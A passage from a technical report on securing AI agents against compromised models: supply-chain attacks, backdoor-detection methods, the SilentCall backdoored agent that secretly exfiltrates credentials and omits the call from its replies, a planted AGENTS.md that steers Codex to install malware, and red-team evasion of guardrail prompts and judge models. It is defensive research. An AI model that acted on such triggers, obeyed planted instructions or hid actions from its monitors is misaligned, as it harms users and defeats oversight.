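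The researchers then traced how the names of flagged models moved through 1,156 Python files from 817 projects and searched for recurring patterns. None of the patterns included a check of the model's origin or hash. Where the code tested a condition before loading a model, the test determined which model to load or whether a copy was already on the machine. In 533 places, a project loaded a flagged model in a way that matched the reported flaw and could run hidden code. In 272 of these, the loading function had no safeguard, and in the other 261 the developer had omitted or disabled one.

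This is weaker evidence of neglect than it appears. The search kept only the 50 most frequent patterns for each programming framework, so it could have missed a check that only a few projects made. The researchers also removed most text strings from their data before searching. A developer who pins a model to a commit normally writes the commit's hash as a text string, so the search would probably have missed pinning too. Some companies may approve models before their developers write any code that uses them. Because the study started from flagged models, it also left out any team that had checked the warnings and chosen a different model.

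The most widely quoted survey figure is less relevant because it comes from a question about general readiness. According to Cisco (2026), 83% of organisations it surveyed had planned to deploy agents at the start of 2025, but only 29% felt ready to do so securely. A company could feel ready without ever having checked a model, or feel unprepared for reasons unrelated to models. Cisco sells security products, and its announcement doesn't give the sample size.

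Evidence on model inventories is also indirect. A 2026 OWASP report cites IBM data showing that only 37% of organisations have a policy for detecting AI tools that staff use without approval, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. A company can't check a model it doesn't know about, but having a detection policy doesn't mean the company checks the models it finds.

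It is therefore plausible that teams seldom check for a compromised model, and the interviews and code studies support this. None of these sources measures how often teams check.

### Why the model escapes review

A review of ordinary software often starts with a list of known flaws. At most of the companies represented at the summit, developers chose their own components, and security teams stepped in only when a dependency scanner flagged a problem. Models rarely trigger that process. Nguyen and colleagues point out that npm and PyPI users have audit tools that warn them about vulnerable packages, while developers who load a flagged model get no equivalent warning. Even with such warnings, developers would not be alerted to a backdoor that nobody had discovered.

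Security teams also have little time to look for problems that no tool has reported. *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* (Badlani and Bansal, 2026) cites a survey of 1,450 practitioners by the security vendor Vectra AI, in which 63% of security alerts went unaddressed on a typical day.

Reviewers who look only for bad code will also miss attacks written in ordinary language. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. The components came from npm, PyPI, collections of agent skills and MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Among the MCP servers that Ox flagged, 22% contained prompt injections or poisoned tool descriptions, while 16% ran code during installation or import. Among flagged skills, the figures were 26% and 0%.

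These percentages cover only components Ox had already flagged, so they don't mean that a quarter of all skills are hostile. The magazine doesn't report how many Ox flagged. Ox also sells security products, so it benefits if customers see a new kind of threat. The contrast between injected instructions and code is still useful, because a scanner that looks only for code that runs during installation would have found nothing in the flagged skills. The study did not cover model weights.

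Teams often rely on popularity and brand instead of verifying a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that Hugging Face models with a DOI, a permanent identifier best known from academic papers, had 29 times as many downloads as models without one. The study suggests that a DOI may make a model seem more trustworthy, or that people may prefer models that are already popular and well documented.

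A publisher's reputation is some evidence that a model is sound. A large company has more to lose from publishing a bad model, and many users are more likely than a few to notice an obvious fault. But users are unlikely to notice a backdoor if none of them uses the trigger, and a high benchmark score can't rule one out because the benchmark may not include the trigger either. A marketplace listing is even weaker evidence. Badlani and Bansal describe an experiment in which Ox submitted a malicious test entry to eleven MCP marketplaces, and nine accepted it without review.

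Customers of hosted models have to rely on reputation and contracts because they can't inspect the weights. A contract can specify where data is stored and who pays if something goes wrong, but it can't show what the model learned in training.

It is less clear that nobody is responsible for checking models. In a survey of 650 chief information security officers by Splunk, Cisco's security and data-analysis business, nearly all said they were responsible for AI governance and risk management (*Splunk Report*, 2026). But that general responsibility doesn't determine who checks a particular download. Nguyen and colleagues found that frameworks make safeguards optional and model hubs publish warnings, but both largely leave it to users to act.

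Responsibility can also be split within a company. The OWASP report argues that AI safety and AI security should no longer be separate teams when an agent acts on live data without supervision. Both teams could easily miss a backdoor if one looks for intruders and the other evaluates the model's ordinary answers.

Another likely reason is that an agent often doesn't need new access. Badlani and Bansal observe that agents inherit permissions from the environment they run in. A new employee needs an account that someone has to approve, but an agent started from a developer's terminal can use the developer's existing credentials, so it may never trigger an access request that would lead to a review. To address this, some companies have begun to block or tightly limit agents' connections to internal systems by default, according to participants at the summit.

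Threat models for agents also tend to begin with the first prompt. OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories on its list of agent risks. The list includes a supply-chain category, but Badlani and Bansal explain that it concerns components an agent loads while running. OWASP covers supply-chain problems that exist before deployment in a separate list for language models. A team that used only the agent list could prepare for prompt injection without checking whether its model was already compromised.

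These explanations fit the available evidence, but they are mostly untested. Nguyen and colleagues did not ask developers why they used flagged models, but they suggest surveys as a next step.

### The case for checking packages first

Teams may also have a good reason to address other risks first. In an August 2026 Help Net Security interview, *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first*, Jaushin Lee argued that most current incidents affect developers' workflows and open-source packages. He said manipulated model weights were a real threat but appeared mainly in research and conference demonstrations. If a company could take on only one project, he would generally have it divide its development network into isolated parts so that a compromised machine could not reach the rest. Lee runs Zentera Systems, which sells this kind of isolation, but recent incidents support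 his description of where attacks occur.

One example is LiteLLM, a gateway that lets programs reach models from many providers through one interface. Many agent frameworks depend on it. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI that stole passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) attributes the attack to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner the project used in its build pipeline. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because it pinned its dependencies.

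Estimates of the damage vary. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes, while Help Net Security reports three hours and nearly 47,000 downloads. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) puts the damage at more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, but these figures come from a summary that the OECD labels as AI-generated.

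Testing a model would not have prevented any of this, because the malicious code was in an ordinary package and the models behind the gateway could have been sound. Ordinary precautions with packages did help, at least in March. But on October 21, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published another malicious release, despite the security improvements the company had made since the first attack. In its account of the second attack, LiteLLM (2026) says the attacker had to get past several independent controls.

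Attackers have also targeted agents through files on developers' machines. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a hostile AGENTS.md file that the security company Forever Security found on a customer's computer. The file was written to make Codex install a malicious npm package, and the attack did not depend on a compromised model. Forever's software stopped the attempt, but in the company's own tests, Codex followed the file's instructions more than 90% of the time.

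Packages are also easier to exploit than model weights. An attacker with a stolen publishing token can reach thousands of machines within an hour, and the malicious code can run as soon as someone installs the package. An attacker who wants to use a backdoor in a model has to train the model, persuade people to adopt it and get the trigger into something it reads. Most criminals have little reason to attempt this while package attacks keep working.

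Most teams can therefore reasonably secure their packages and credentials first, but that doesn't justify ignoring the model completely. Pinning a model's commit and recording who published it takes only a few minutes. Lee himself warns against assuming that attacks on weights will remain theoretical, since a single campaign could change that suddenly.

### What the absence of known cases is worth

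No one seems to have publicly confirmed a malicious backdoor in the weights of a widely used model. Lee's account is consistent with this, and Silicon Sands News (2026), a technology newsletter, wrote in August that no public evidence establishes a hidden backdoor in any named Chinese open-weight model. Both are commentary, and neither is based on a systematic examination of popular models.

In early 2024, the security company JFrog documented more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, but they attacked through code that ran when a program loaded the file, not through altered weights. PoisonGPT did have altered weights, but its creators made it as a demonstration. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained its model to write insecure code.

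Scanner results don't settle the question either. By April 2025, Hugging Face and Protect AI had flagged 352,000 suspicious or unsafe issues in 51,700 models, but Silicon Sands News rightly cautions that these were leads to investigate, not confirmed attacks. Nguyen and colleagues found no backdoors among the flaws reported for 289 models in their code sample. However, Protect AI's backdoor category covers hidden changes to a model's architecture, so it probably would not have included a backdoor learned through poisoned training.

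How reassuring this is depends on how likely someone would be to discover a backdoor. Suppose that ten widely used models had backdoors, and that each had an independent chance d of being exposed by now. The chance that none would have come to light is

(1 − d)¹⁰.

Nobody knows the real value of d. If it were 50%, the chance would be about 0.1%, so the lack of known cases would be strong evidence against there being ten such models. If it were 5%, the chance would be about 60%, and the lack of known cases would be very weak evidence.

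The chance that investigators would trace an incident to a backdoored model may be low. After the March attack, LiteLLM confirmed that its earlier releases were clean by comparing them with the source code in its repository, but investigators can't check a model's weights this way. If a backdoor made an agent install a malicious package after reading a bug report, they would probably blame prompt injection. To identify the backdoor, they would have to suspect one and compare the model's response with that of a clean version.

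A widely exploited backdoor would be easier to discover because its victims would all have used the same model, their agents might have run similar commands, and researchers could study the weights indefinitely. The lack of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals are not widely exploiting backdoors in popular models. It is much weaker evidence against a dormant backdoor or one meant for a single company. For an obscure adapter with a few hundred downloads, it is hardly evidence at all, because probably nobody has checked it.

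### Questions for an integration review

Infosecurity Magazine lists three questions that Ox recommends asking about an agent's tools: who controls them, whether the team can verify the code they run, and whether the team will know when that code changes. Reviewers can ask similar questions about a model, but they have to consider its training data and behaviour as well as its files. They also have to ask what the agent can do and who can influence it. Some of the answers would be worrying for the team in the original example, which uses an open-weight coding model and a stranger's adapter.

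| Question | The team's answer |
|---|---|
| Which exact files are in use, and who published each one? | The team knows the model's name but kept no hashes. A stranger published the adapter. |
| What data went into the model and the adapter? | The team has no list for either. |
| Has anyone tested the model, adapter and harness together and examined the agent's actions? | A developer tried a few dozen tasks and looked mainly at the results. |
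| Who outside the team can put text in front of the agent? | Anyone who can file a bug report. |
| What can the agent do without a person's approval? | It can run commands, install packages and start a release by changing the version number. |
| Which changes would require a new review? | The team has not decided, so a new adapter could go straight into use. |
| Who can reject the model or withdraw it later? | The developer who wanted to use the model also approved it. Nobody is responsible for withdrawing it. |

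The answers are more worrying together, because the stranger who supplied the adapter could also file the bug report that triggers a backdoor in it. The team could make such an attack much harder by removing the adapter or requiring a person to approve every release, and neither change would take much effort.

Another team might use a hosted model from a large provider, work only on private code and not allow its agent to publish. That team would still have to trust the provider, but it could reasonably record the model's version, limit the agent's credentials and spend most of its remaining effort on packages.

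## Testing a model for hidden behaviour before deployment

Suppose the team in the earlier example wants to test the stranger's adapter for a backdoor before deciding to keep it. Regression tests would not help, since they only check whether the agent still does its usual work. Running thousands of varied tasks and watching for a harmful action would work only if one of the tasks happened to contain the trigger, which nobody on the team knows.

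### Why random tests rarely find a trigger

If a random test prompt contains the trigger with probability q, then k independent prompts contain it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

When q is one in a million and k is 10,000, the chance that at least one prompt contains the trigger is about 1%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3 million prompts. Even then, testing reveals the hidden behaviour only if the model acts on the trigger and somebody notices.

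Backdoors that also respond to part of their trigger are easier to set off by accident. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that a single token from the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor about half the time in one very small model, while results varied in larger models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also produce harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. In such cases, q is the chance of hitting any version of the trigger that works, which the tester doesn't know either.

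More prompts would make no difference for other kinds of trigger. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks triggered by fine-tuning the model, or by several short strings spread over a conversation. A trigger can also be a date. If a backdoor becomes active next year, 10,000 tests run this week will all miss it. The tests are not independent, because they all run before the trigger date. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also lists tool descriptions, permissions and the state that builds up over many turns as possible triggers.

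Researchers have therefore looked for methods that rely less on luck.

| Method | What the tester needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the trigger from memorised training data | The weights | A string that changes the model's behaviour |
| Probing internal activations | The weights, and usually some prompts that contain the trigger | Prompts that the model processes unusually |
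| Comparing the model with its base or another clean model | The weights of both models, and often enough computing power to train one | Subjects on which the two differ, or an unusually large change in the weights |
| Watching tool calls in trial runs | Only the ability to run the agent | A harmful action, if something in the trial sets it off |

A customer of a hosted model can only watch tool calls, because every other method in the table requires the weights.

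### Recovering a trigger from the model's memory

Backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that created the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft based the company's detection tool on this tendency.

The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. A backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its words, then extracts the strings that keep recurring.

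Next, it adds each candidate string x to a few ordinary prompts and calculates

score(x) = γA(x) + δH(x) + ζB(x).

A measures how strongly the model attends to x while processing the rest of the prompt, H measures how unpredictable its output is, and B measures how probable its usual answer remains. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms. A real trigger tends to lower A, H and B because the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, settles on the attacker's response and stops giving its usual answer. The scanner keeps the ten strings with the lowest scores and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

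The main test used 41 backdoored models, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, that gave a fixed hostile reply whenever the trigger appeared. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of them (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. In the five it missed, the trigger either didn't stand out among the recurring strings or wasn't among the final ten.

All 41 models had the same trigger and the same reply. They differed in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed, so the result is stronger evidence of how well the scanner handles different models than of how well it handles different backdoors. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, which probably encouraged memorisation. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in their own backdoored model, which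 was trained on a dataset where about 5% of examples contained the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested the scanner on six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, and it detected five. In four, it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The researchers find this kind of backdoor harder to detect because the model's output varies, so a trigger makes that output only slightly more predictable.

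The test for insecure code is also more prone to false alarms. It flags a model if any of the ten strings more than doubles the usual rate of flaws on 20 prompts. If a clean model normally writes 2 flawed answers in 20, a harmless string would produce 5 or more about 4% of the time by chance. If the ten strings are independent, at least one would do so in about a third of scans. The strings that exposed the five backdoored models produced flaws in 45% to 90% of answers, so chance doesn't explain those detections. But the result of no false alarms in 13 models comes from the test with fixed replies and may not apply to this one.

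The scanner can find candidate strings without knowing what harm to expect, but its last step needs a measure of harm. The researchers used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code. Detecting an agent's harmful tool calls would require a third. Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss triggers that a developer planted to identify copies of a model, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

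### What 13 clean models can show

If the scanner's true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in 13 clean models is (1 − f)¹³. This falls to 5% when

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206.

The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 21%.

Suppose a model hub scans 100,000 models and one in every 1,000 has a backdoor. The scanner would flag about 88 of the 100 bad models. With a false-alarm rate of 20.6%, it would also flag about 20,600 clean ones, so a flagged model would be bad only about 0.4% of the time. A larger clean sample would narrow the range:

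| Clean models tested with no false alarms | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | Chance that a flagged model is bad, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 20.6% | 0.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 47% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 90% |

These are worst cases, and the real rate may be far lower. Measuring it would require scanning a few thousand clean models like those on a real hub, including merged, quantized and heavily fine-tuned ones.

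A flag from this scanner is also easier to check than most alarms, because it comes with a string that a reviewer can try on the model to see whether it triggers harmful or merely odd behaviour.

If a team has a particular reason to suspect the stranger's adapter and puts the chance of a backdoor at 10%, a flag would raise that chance to at least 32%, and a clean scan would lower it to between 1.3% and 1.7%. These figures assume that the scanner catches 87.8% of the backdoors strangers actually plant, which is optimistic if those backdoors differ from the one in the experiment.

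### Reading a model's internal activations

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these activations as input. It usually calculates w · h + b, where h is the list of activations and the tester has fitted w and b to labelled examples. In the follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, a probe separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly.

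A probe can only classify the prompts it is given, so it cannot detect hidden behaviour if none of the test prompts contains the trigger. Probing is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to clearing one before deployment.

Researchers can also break activations down into features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. *LLM Forensics* (2026) did this for models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched language after a trigger. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch, while removing certain other features suppressed it. A tester who finds a feature that marks the trigger may therefore not have found the part of the model that causes the harmful behaviour.

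In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) looked for features in the difference between a base model's activations and those of its fine-tuned copy. The fine-tuned model had 360 million parameters and wrote insecure database queries when the prompt mentioned a particular year. The best feature was active only on triggered prompts (perfect precision), but it was active on just a quarter of them (25% recall).

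The low recall comes from the scoring method. Each feature counted as active on only its top 125 of the 2,500 test samples (5%), but 500 samples contained the trigger, so no feature could have scored above 25% recall. A more serious problem for a tester is that Kumar picked the best feature out of thousands using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger.

Some evidence suggests that a tester can manage without such labels. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), trigger tokens stood out from most other tokens in how features interacted, even though the tool that extracted the features had not been trained on any text containing the trigger. The experiment used a toy model with 33 million parameters and a fixed trigger phrase.

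On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Qin, Hua and colleagues described trying to reconstruct triggers defined by their meaning, such as a statement about the year. They assumed that the tester already knew the harmful action. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to get a poisoned model to output its own trigger, which a tester could then try.

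### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues' method needs neither the trigger nor any idea of the harm. The tester takes a public model that is presumably clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The tester then gives both models a wider range of prompts and calculates

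s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) − h′ₗ(x)‖,

where hₗ(x) and h′ₗ(x) are the two models' activations at layer l for prompt x. A high total means that the suspect processes that prompt in a way the copy never learned.

The score also rises for prompts that are close to the trigger in meaning. One of the researchers' backdoors activated when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers compared the models on 518 subjects, with ten prompts for each. Ordinary messages about Harry Potter scored 3.3 standard deviations above the average subject, and obsession with a fictional series in general scored 2.6 above it. A tester who had never thought of the exact trigger could still have seen where to look. In the earlier formula, q becomes the chance of trying a prompt close to the trigger in meaning, which is far larger than the chance of hitting the trigger itself.

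On eight backdoored models, the method ranked relevant subjects well above others. Its rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.91, where 1 is a perfect order and a random order scored 0.16 to 0.31. The signal was weaker in tests for political censorship in two Chinese models, and the ranking for DeepSeek's model was little better than random (0.21 against 0.16).

The method ranks subjects for a reviewer, who has to judge whether those at the top are suspicious, so it has no false-alarm rate comparable to the scanner's. The researchers treat the top 5% of the 518 subjects, about 26, as outliers, but a clean model would have roughly that many too. A language model wrote the prompts and rated their relevance. The researchers had asked for a few subjects close to the triggers, so the results look somewhat better than those of a blind search would.

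The method also loses its main advantage if the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no other phrases are close to it in meaning. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner is designed for strings, so the two methods could complement each other. Haselhorst and colleagues found that their matched copy could strengthen the weak traces of memorised poison that the scanner depends on.

All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and each audit takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter backdoor to avoid detection, it worked in fewer than half of the triggered tests, but the warning signal also weakened. They call this analysis preliminary.

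### SilentCall

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a backdoored agent and tried four ways of detecting it. As in Kerkoporta, the attacker is the model's publisher. The agent works normally until the date in its standing instructions reaches a chosen year. From then on, it makes the tool call that the user's task requires, adds another that sends the user's credentials to the attacker, and mentions only the legitimate work in its reply.

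The researchers generated about 9,000 software-engineering conversations. They made a clean version of each, with an earlier year and the original tool calls, and a poisoned version, with the trigger year and one extra tool call. They fine-tuned open-weight models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on both versions, and trained separate copies on the clean versions alone for comparison.

The poisoned models made the harmful call in at least 99.6% of 1,000 test requests when the trigger was present, and in at most 0.6% when it was absent. They made it alongside the correct call 95% to 97% of the time, which hid it among real work. None of their replies mentioned the harmful call at normal settings. The original model mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time when the researchers showed it the same call and its result.

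The model learned to leave the extra call out of its replies because the researchers had copied the replies in the poisoned examples from clean conversations, which had no such call. Nothing in the basic training rewarded the model for keeping quiet. A user who reads only an agent's summaries would have no warning of the call.

On 18 benchmarks, the larger poisoned models averaged within 0.6 points of the original. The smaller ones lost about 6 points, a drop that benign fine-tuning can also cause.

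The researchers also trained the smaller model 161 times with different amounts of poisoned and clean data. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data. This supports Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, although this backdoor required more than the 250 documents in their study. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model often made the harmful call without the trigger, which would make the backdoor easier to detect.

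### Four attempts to catch it

Three of the four detection methods worked. The most accessible one inspects each tool call before it runs. A small classifier, trained on 11,671 unrelated tool calls, rates each call as safe, questionable or critical. A language model then reads the conversation around each critical call and judges whether the user's request justifies it.

On 10,007 calls, the classifier alone caught every harmful call but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate ones. Adding a 2-billion-parameter judge cut false alarms to 1.73% and still caught every harmful call, but added about half a second per call on average. A smaller judge missed two harmful calls that the classifier had caught. At a false alarm rate of 1.73%, an agent that makes 200 legitimate calls a day would trigger three or four false alarms.

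Every harmful call in this test was the same command in a different conversation, so the perfect detection rate shows only that the monitor catches that command consistently.

In a trial before deployment, the monitor can only flag calls that the agent makes. If the team tested SilentCall with a date before the trigger year, it would see almost nothing. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest varying whatever could differ in real use, such as the context, the tools and the sampling settings, and testing further wherever the behaviour begins to change. The example team could easily add future dates, other account names and different sets of tools to its trial tasks. That would catch a backdoor triggered by a simple condition, but not one triggered by an arbitrary string.

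Another method makes the model's choices more random. A model gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ and picks it with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature. Raising T gives unlikely tokens a better chance, so behaviour that normally needs a trigger can slip out without one. At T = 2, the poisoned models made the harmful call on 2% to 4% of ordinary prompts. The model trained only on clean data never made it in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, 200 prompts would be enough to see the call at least once with a probability of about 98%.

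The researchers recognised the call by searching for a known string, which a real tester wouldn't have. A clean model could hardly have produced that string by chance, so the 12,000 clean trials do not show how often a real tester would get a false alarm. The monitor could flag suspicious calls instead, as the researchers suggest, but its false-alarm rate of 1.73% is close to the rate the tester is trying to detect. Repetition might help, since a backdoor would keep sending data to the same place.

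A model hub could also compare a suspect model's weights with those of its base model. The researchers measured how far the distribution of weights had shifted in each part of the model and took the largest shift. This shift was 2.2 times as large after poisoned fine-tuning as after clean fine-tuning in the smaller model, and 1.46 times as large in the larger model. But the larger model shifted more after clean fine-tuning (0.0280) than the smaller one did after poisoned fine-tuning (0.0067), so no single threshold would work. The hub would have to train a clean model with the suspect model's recipe for comparison, and the publisher may not have described that recipe truthfully.

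Comparing scores on safety and factuality benchmarks failed to detect the backdoor, and on one of them the poisoned models even scored better than the clean ones. These benchmarks missed the backdoor for the same reason that coding benchmarks do.

The study covers one trigger, one harmful command and two models from the same family. It is good evidence that an agent's actions can reveal a backdoor when its replies don't, but it doesn't show how well any of the three successful methods would work on an unfamiliar backdoor.

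### What further training removes

A team that suspects a backdoor may not be able to remove it with further training. Ordinary fine-tuning weakened the backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents but left some of the behaviour, and safety training failed to remove the backdoors studied in *Sleeper Agents*.

Huang, Puri and colleagues tested whether removing a known backdoor, B, from a model also removes an original one, A, that the defender doesn't know (*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, August 2026). The defender installs B, then trains the model to behave normally when B's trigger appears. The researchers tried this on an 8-billion-parameter agent with tasks such as managing files and bank accounts. A's triggers included locations, network addresses and languages.

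Installing B erased A in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the others, A survived fully or partly, or A's trigger began to set off B's action. This last outcome could mislead a tester who checked only for A's original action, because the trigger would still work.

Unlearning B then removed most of what was left. A's success rate was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the researchers trained the model simply to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when they trained it to acknowledge B's trigger and refuse the harmful action. An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. With two to four original backdoors, installing B erased each one only about 36% of the time, although unlearning B afterwards brought the success rates of 19 of 21 below 5%.

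Training can remove an action without removing the model's ability to recognise the trigger. Models that had learned to refuse still recognised B's trigger every time. In one cleaned model, the researchers found traces of A's trigger in the middle layers, although the model's answer was normal. Such traces do no harm by themselves, but they show that a model can behave normally while part of a backdoor remains.

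These results come from one model and one set of test tasks. The model had also learned to output a fixed phrase when it recognised a trigger, which made recognition easy to measure, but a real attacker wouldn't want this. Triggers of the same general type shared a phrase, which may explain why A never survived intact when B's trigger was of the same type. A defender who doesn't know A could match its trigger type only by luck.

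As with ordinary fine-tuning, a team that doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether the treatment has worked. Discarding the adapter and using the base model alone would be simpler and safer for the example team.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. Its two main kinds of construction hide the backdoor from different testers.

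One proof applies to a tester who can query a classifier but not look inside it. The attacker adds a digital signature check to the classifier. An input triggers the hidden behaviour only if one part of it is a valid signature for the rest, and only the attacker can produce such signatures. This makes q in the formula for random testing so small that no feasible k helps. With the usual 128-bit security, a tester would need on the order of 2¹²⁸ attempts. The proof does not cover a tester who can read the network and might see the added check.

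The other construction stays hidden from a tester who has the complete network and its training data. The attacker trains the network normally but secretly chooses the random numbers the training method uses, which look ordinary to anyone without the attacker's secret. The proof covers particular simple learning methods, such as one that trains only a final step on top of fixed random features. It assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, much as modern cryptography does.

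The theorem rules out a detector that would catch every possible backdoor in every kind of model. It doesn't rule out detecting backdoors planted by fine-tuning a language model on poisoned examples, and the experiments above show that many of these can be detected. They left memorised examples, unusual activations or shifted weights because nobody had used cryptography to make them provably undetectable.

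"Undetectable" in this proof also applies to tests that look for the backdoor before anyone uses it. When an attacker uses a backdoor in an agent, the agent has to make a tool call, and a monitor can inspect that call without information about the trigger or the weights.

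## Limiting the damage a compromised model can do

A model can pass every test its users know how to run and still be compromised, so the team in the earlier example has to ask how much harm its agent could do if it were. In May, CISA and agencies from four other countries released joint guidance that takes a similar approach, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (CISA, 2026). As quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, it advises organizations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritize resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency.

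Most of the measures are ordinary security engineering. They restrict what a program can do, so a team can apply them without knowing what might go wrong with the model.

### What NVIDIA found in deployed agents

NVIDIA's red team spent six months attacking agents, from simple coding tools to assistants that run continuously. Its *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published on July 30, 2026, reports that the agents the team could exploit typically lacked access control, had tools that could run arbitrary code, could make unrestricted outgoing network connections, and could read passwords and access keys in plain text.

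The most common weakness was a lack of access control. Several agents held individual users' credentials but accepted requests from anyone on the internal network. The red team could misuse the credentials through the agent, and often managed to copy them and use them elsewhere. NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested or how many had each weakness, so this is an account of its experience rather than a survey. People reach most of the agents through chat, though NVIDIA thinks the patterns apply to any agent.

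The most common defence the red team encountered was an instruction telling the model to avoid risky actions, sometimes backed by a second model that judged inputs or outputs. The team got past both by making a harmful request look legitimate, by building up to it over several messages, or by asking for something routine with a harmful side effect, such as installing a package. They concluded that controls have to operate outside the model.

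A backdoor strengthens that conclusion, because an instruction to behave well is little use if training has taught the model to do something else when the trigger appears. A separate judging model can still help, as it did in the SilentCall experiments, but it is better as an extra check than as the main barrier.

### Six ways to restrict an agent

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. NVIDIA advises matching an agent's permissions to those of the person using it. That may be too permissive if the model could have a backdoor, since an agent used by a maintainer could often publish releases and delete branches. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends the minimum needed for approved tasks, which is a better standard here. Somebody has to work out that minimum, and some tasks will stall until a person grants a missing permission.

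Isolated execution puts the agent in a container or virtual machine. The operating system has to enforce the boundary, because a harness that checks each command cannot monitor what happens after the command starts another program. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from January 2026, also recommends blocking all writes to configuration files, even inside the agent's own workspace. This would stop an agent from adding a hook or changing a package-manager setting that takes effect in a later session. A team can also destroy the environment after each task. A full virtual machine uses more computing power than a container, but NVIDIA considers the difference modest compared with the computing power needed to run the model.

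With default-deny network access, the agent can reach only listed addresses. This blocks the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted, which downloads a program from the attacker's server, and makes stolen data harder to send out. Where such limits were in place, NVIDIA's testers had to do everything through the agent, which slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable. But a malicious package can still come in through an allowed address, and stolen data can still go out through one. The agent also can't look things up freely, which is a real drawback when it needs recent documentation.

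Isolation doesn't protect a password stored inside the isolated environment, so secrets have to be kept out of the agent's reach separately. Even where network limits held, NVIDIA's testers often got agents to reveal credentials in the chat. A credential broker, a separate program that holds the secrets, can issue a short-lived token that works for only one purpose. It is safer still for the broker to make the request itself and return only the result. A Sophos author writing in SC Media recommends this arrangement but found no single project that provides all of it, so a team would have to build part of it.

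Permission to write code should also be separate from permission to publish it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised there. The example team's pipeline does not make that distinction. The agent should be able to propose changes, while a different account merges them and starts the release. The agent must not be able to edit the workflow that enforces this separation. The separation slows every release, including urgent security fixes.

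Isolating an agent achieves little if nobody examines what it publishes, so a person should review each release. The reviewer has to read the actual changes, not just the agent's summary. Even a careful reviewer can miss flaws. With an 80% chance of spotting each planted flaw, the chance of spotting all of ten independent flaws is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Frequent approval requests make review less reliable, because people begin to approve them without looking. NVIDIA warns of this habit but also wants fresh approval for every action that would breach the isolation rules. These two aims are compatible only if the rules already permit most legitimate work, so that such requests are rare.

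| Measure | Against a backdoor | Against drift | Against prompt injection | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Rules out harmful actions that the task doesn't require | Limits what a mistaken command can change | As for a backdoor | Tasks stall when a permission is missing |
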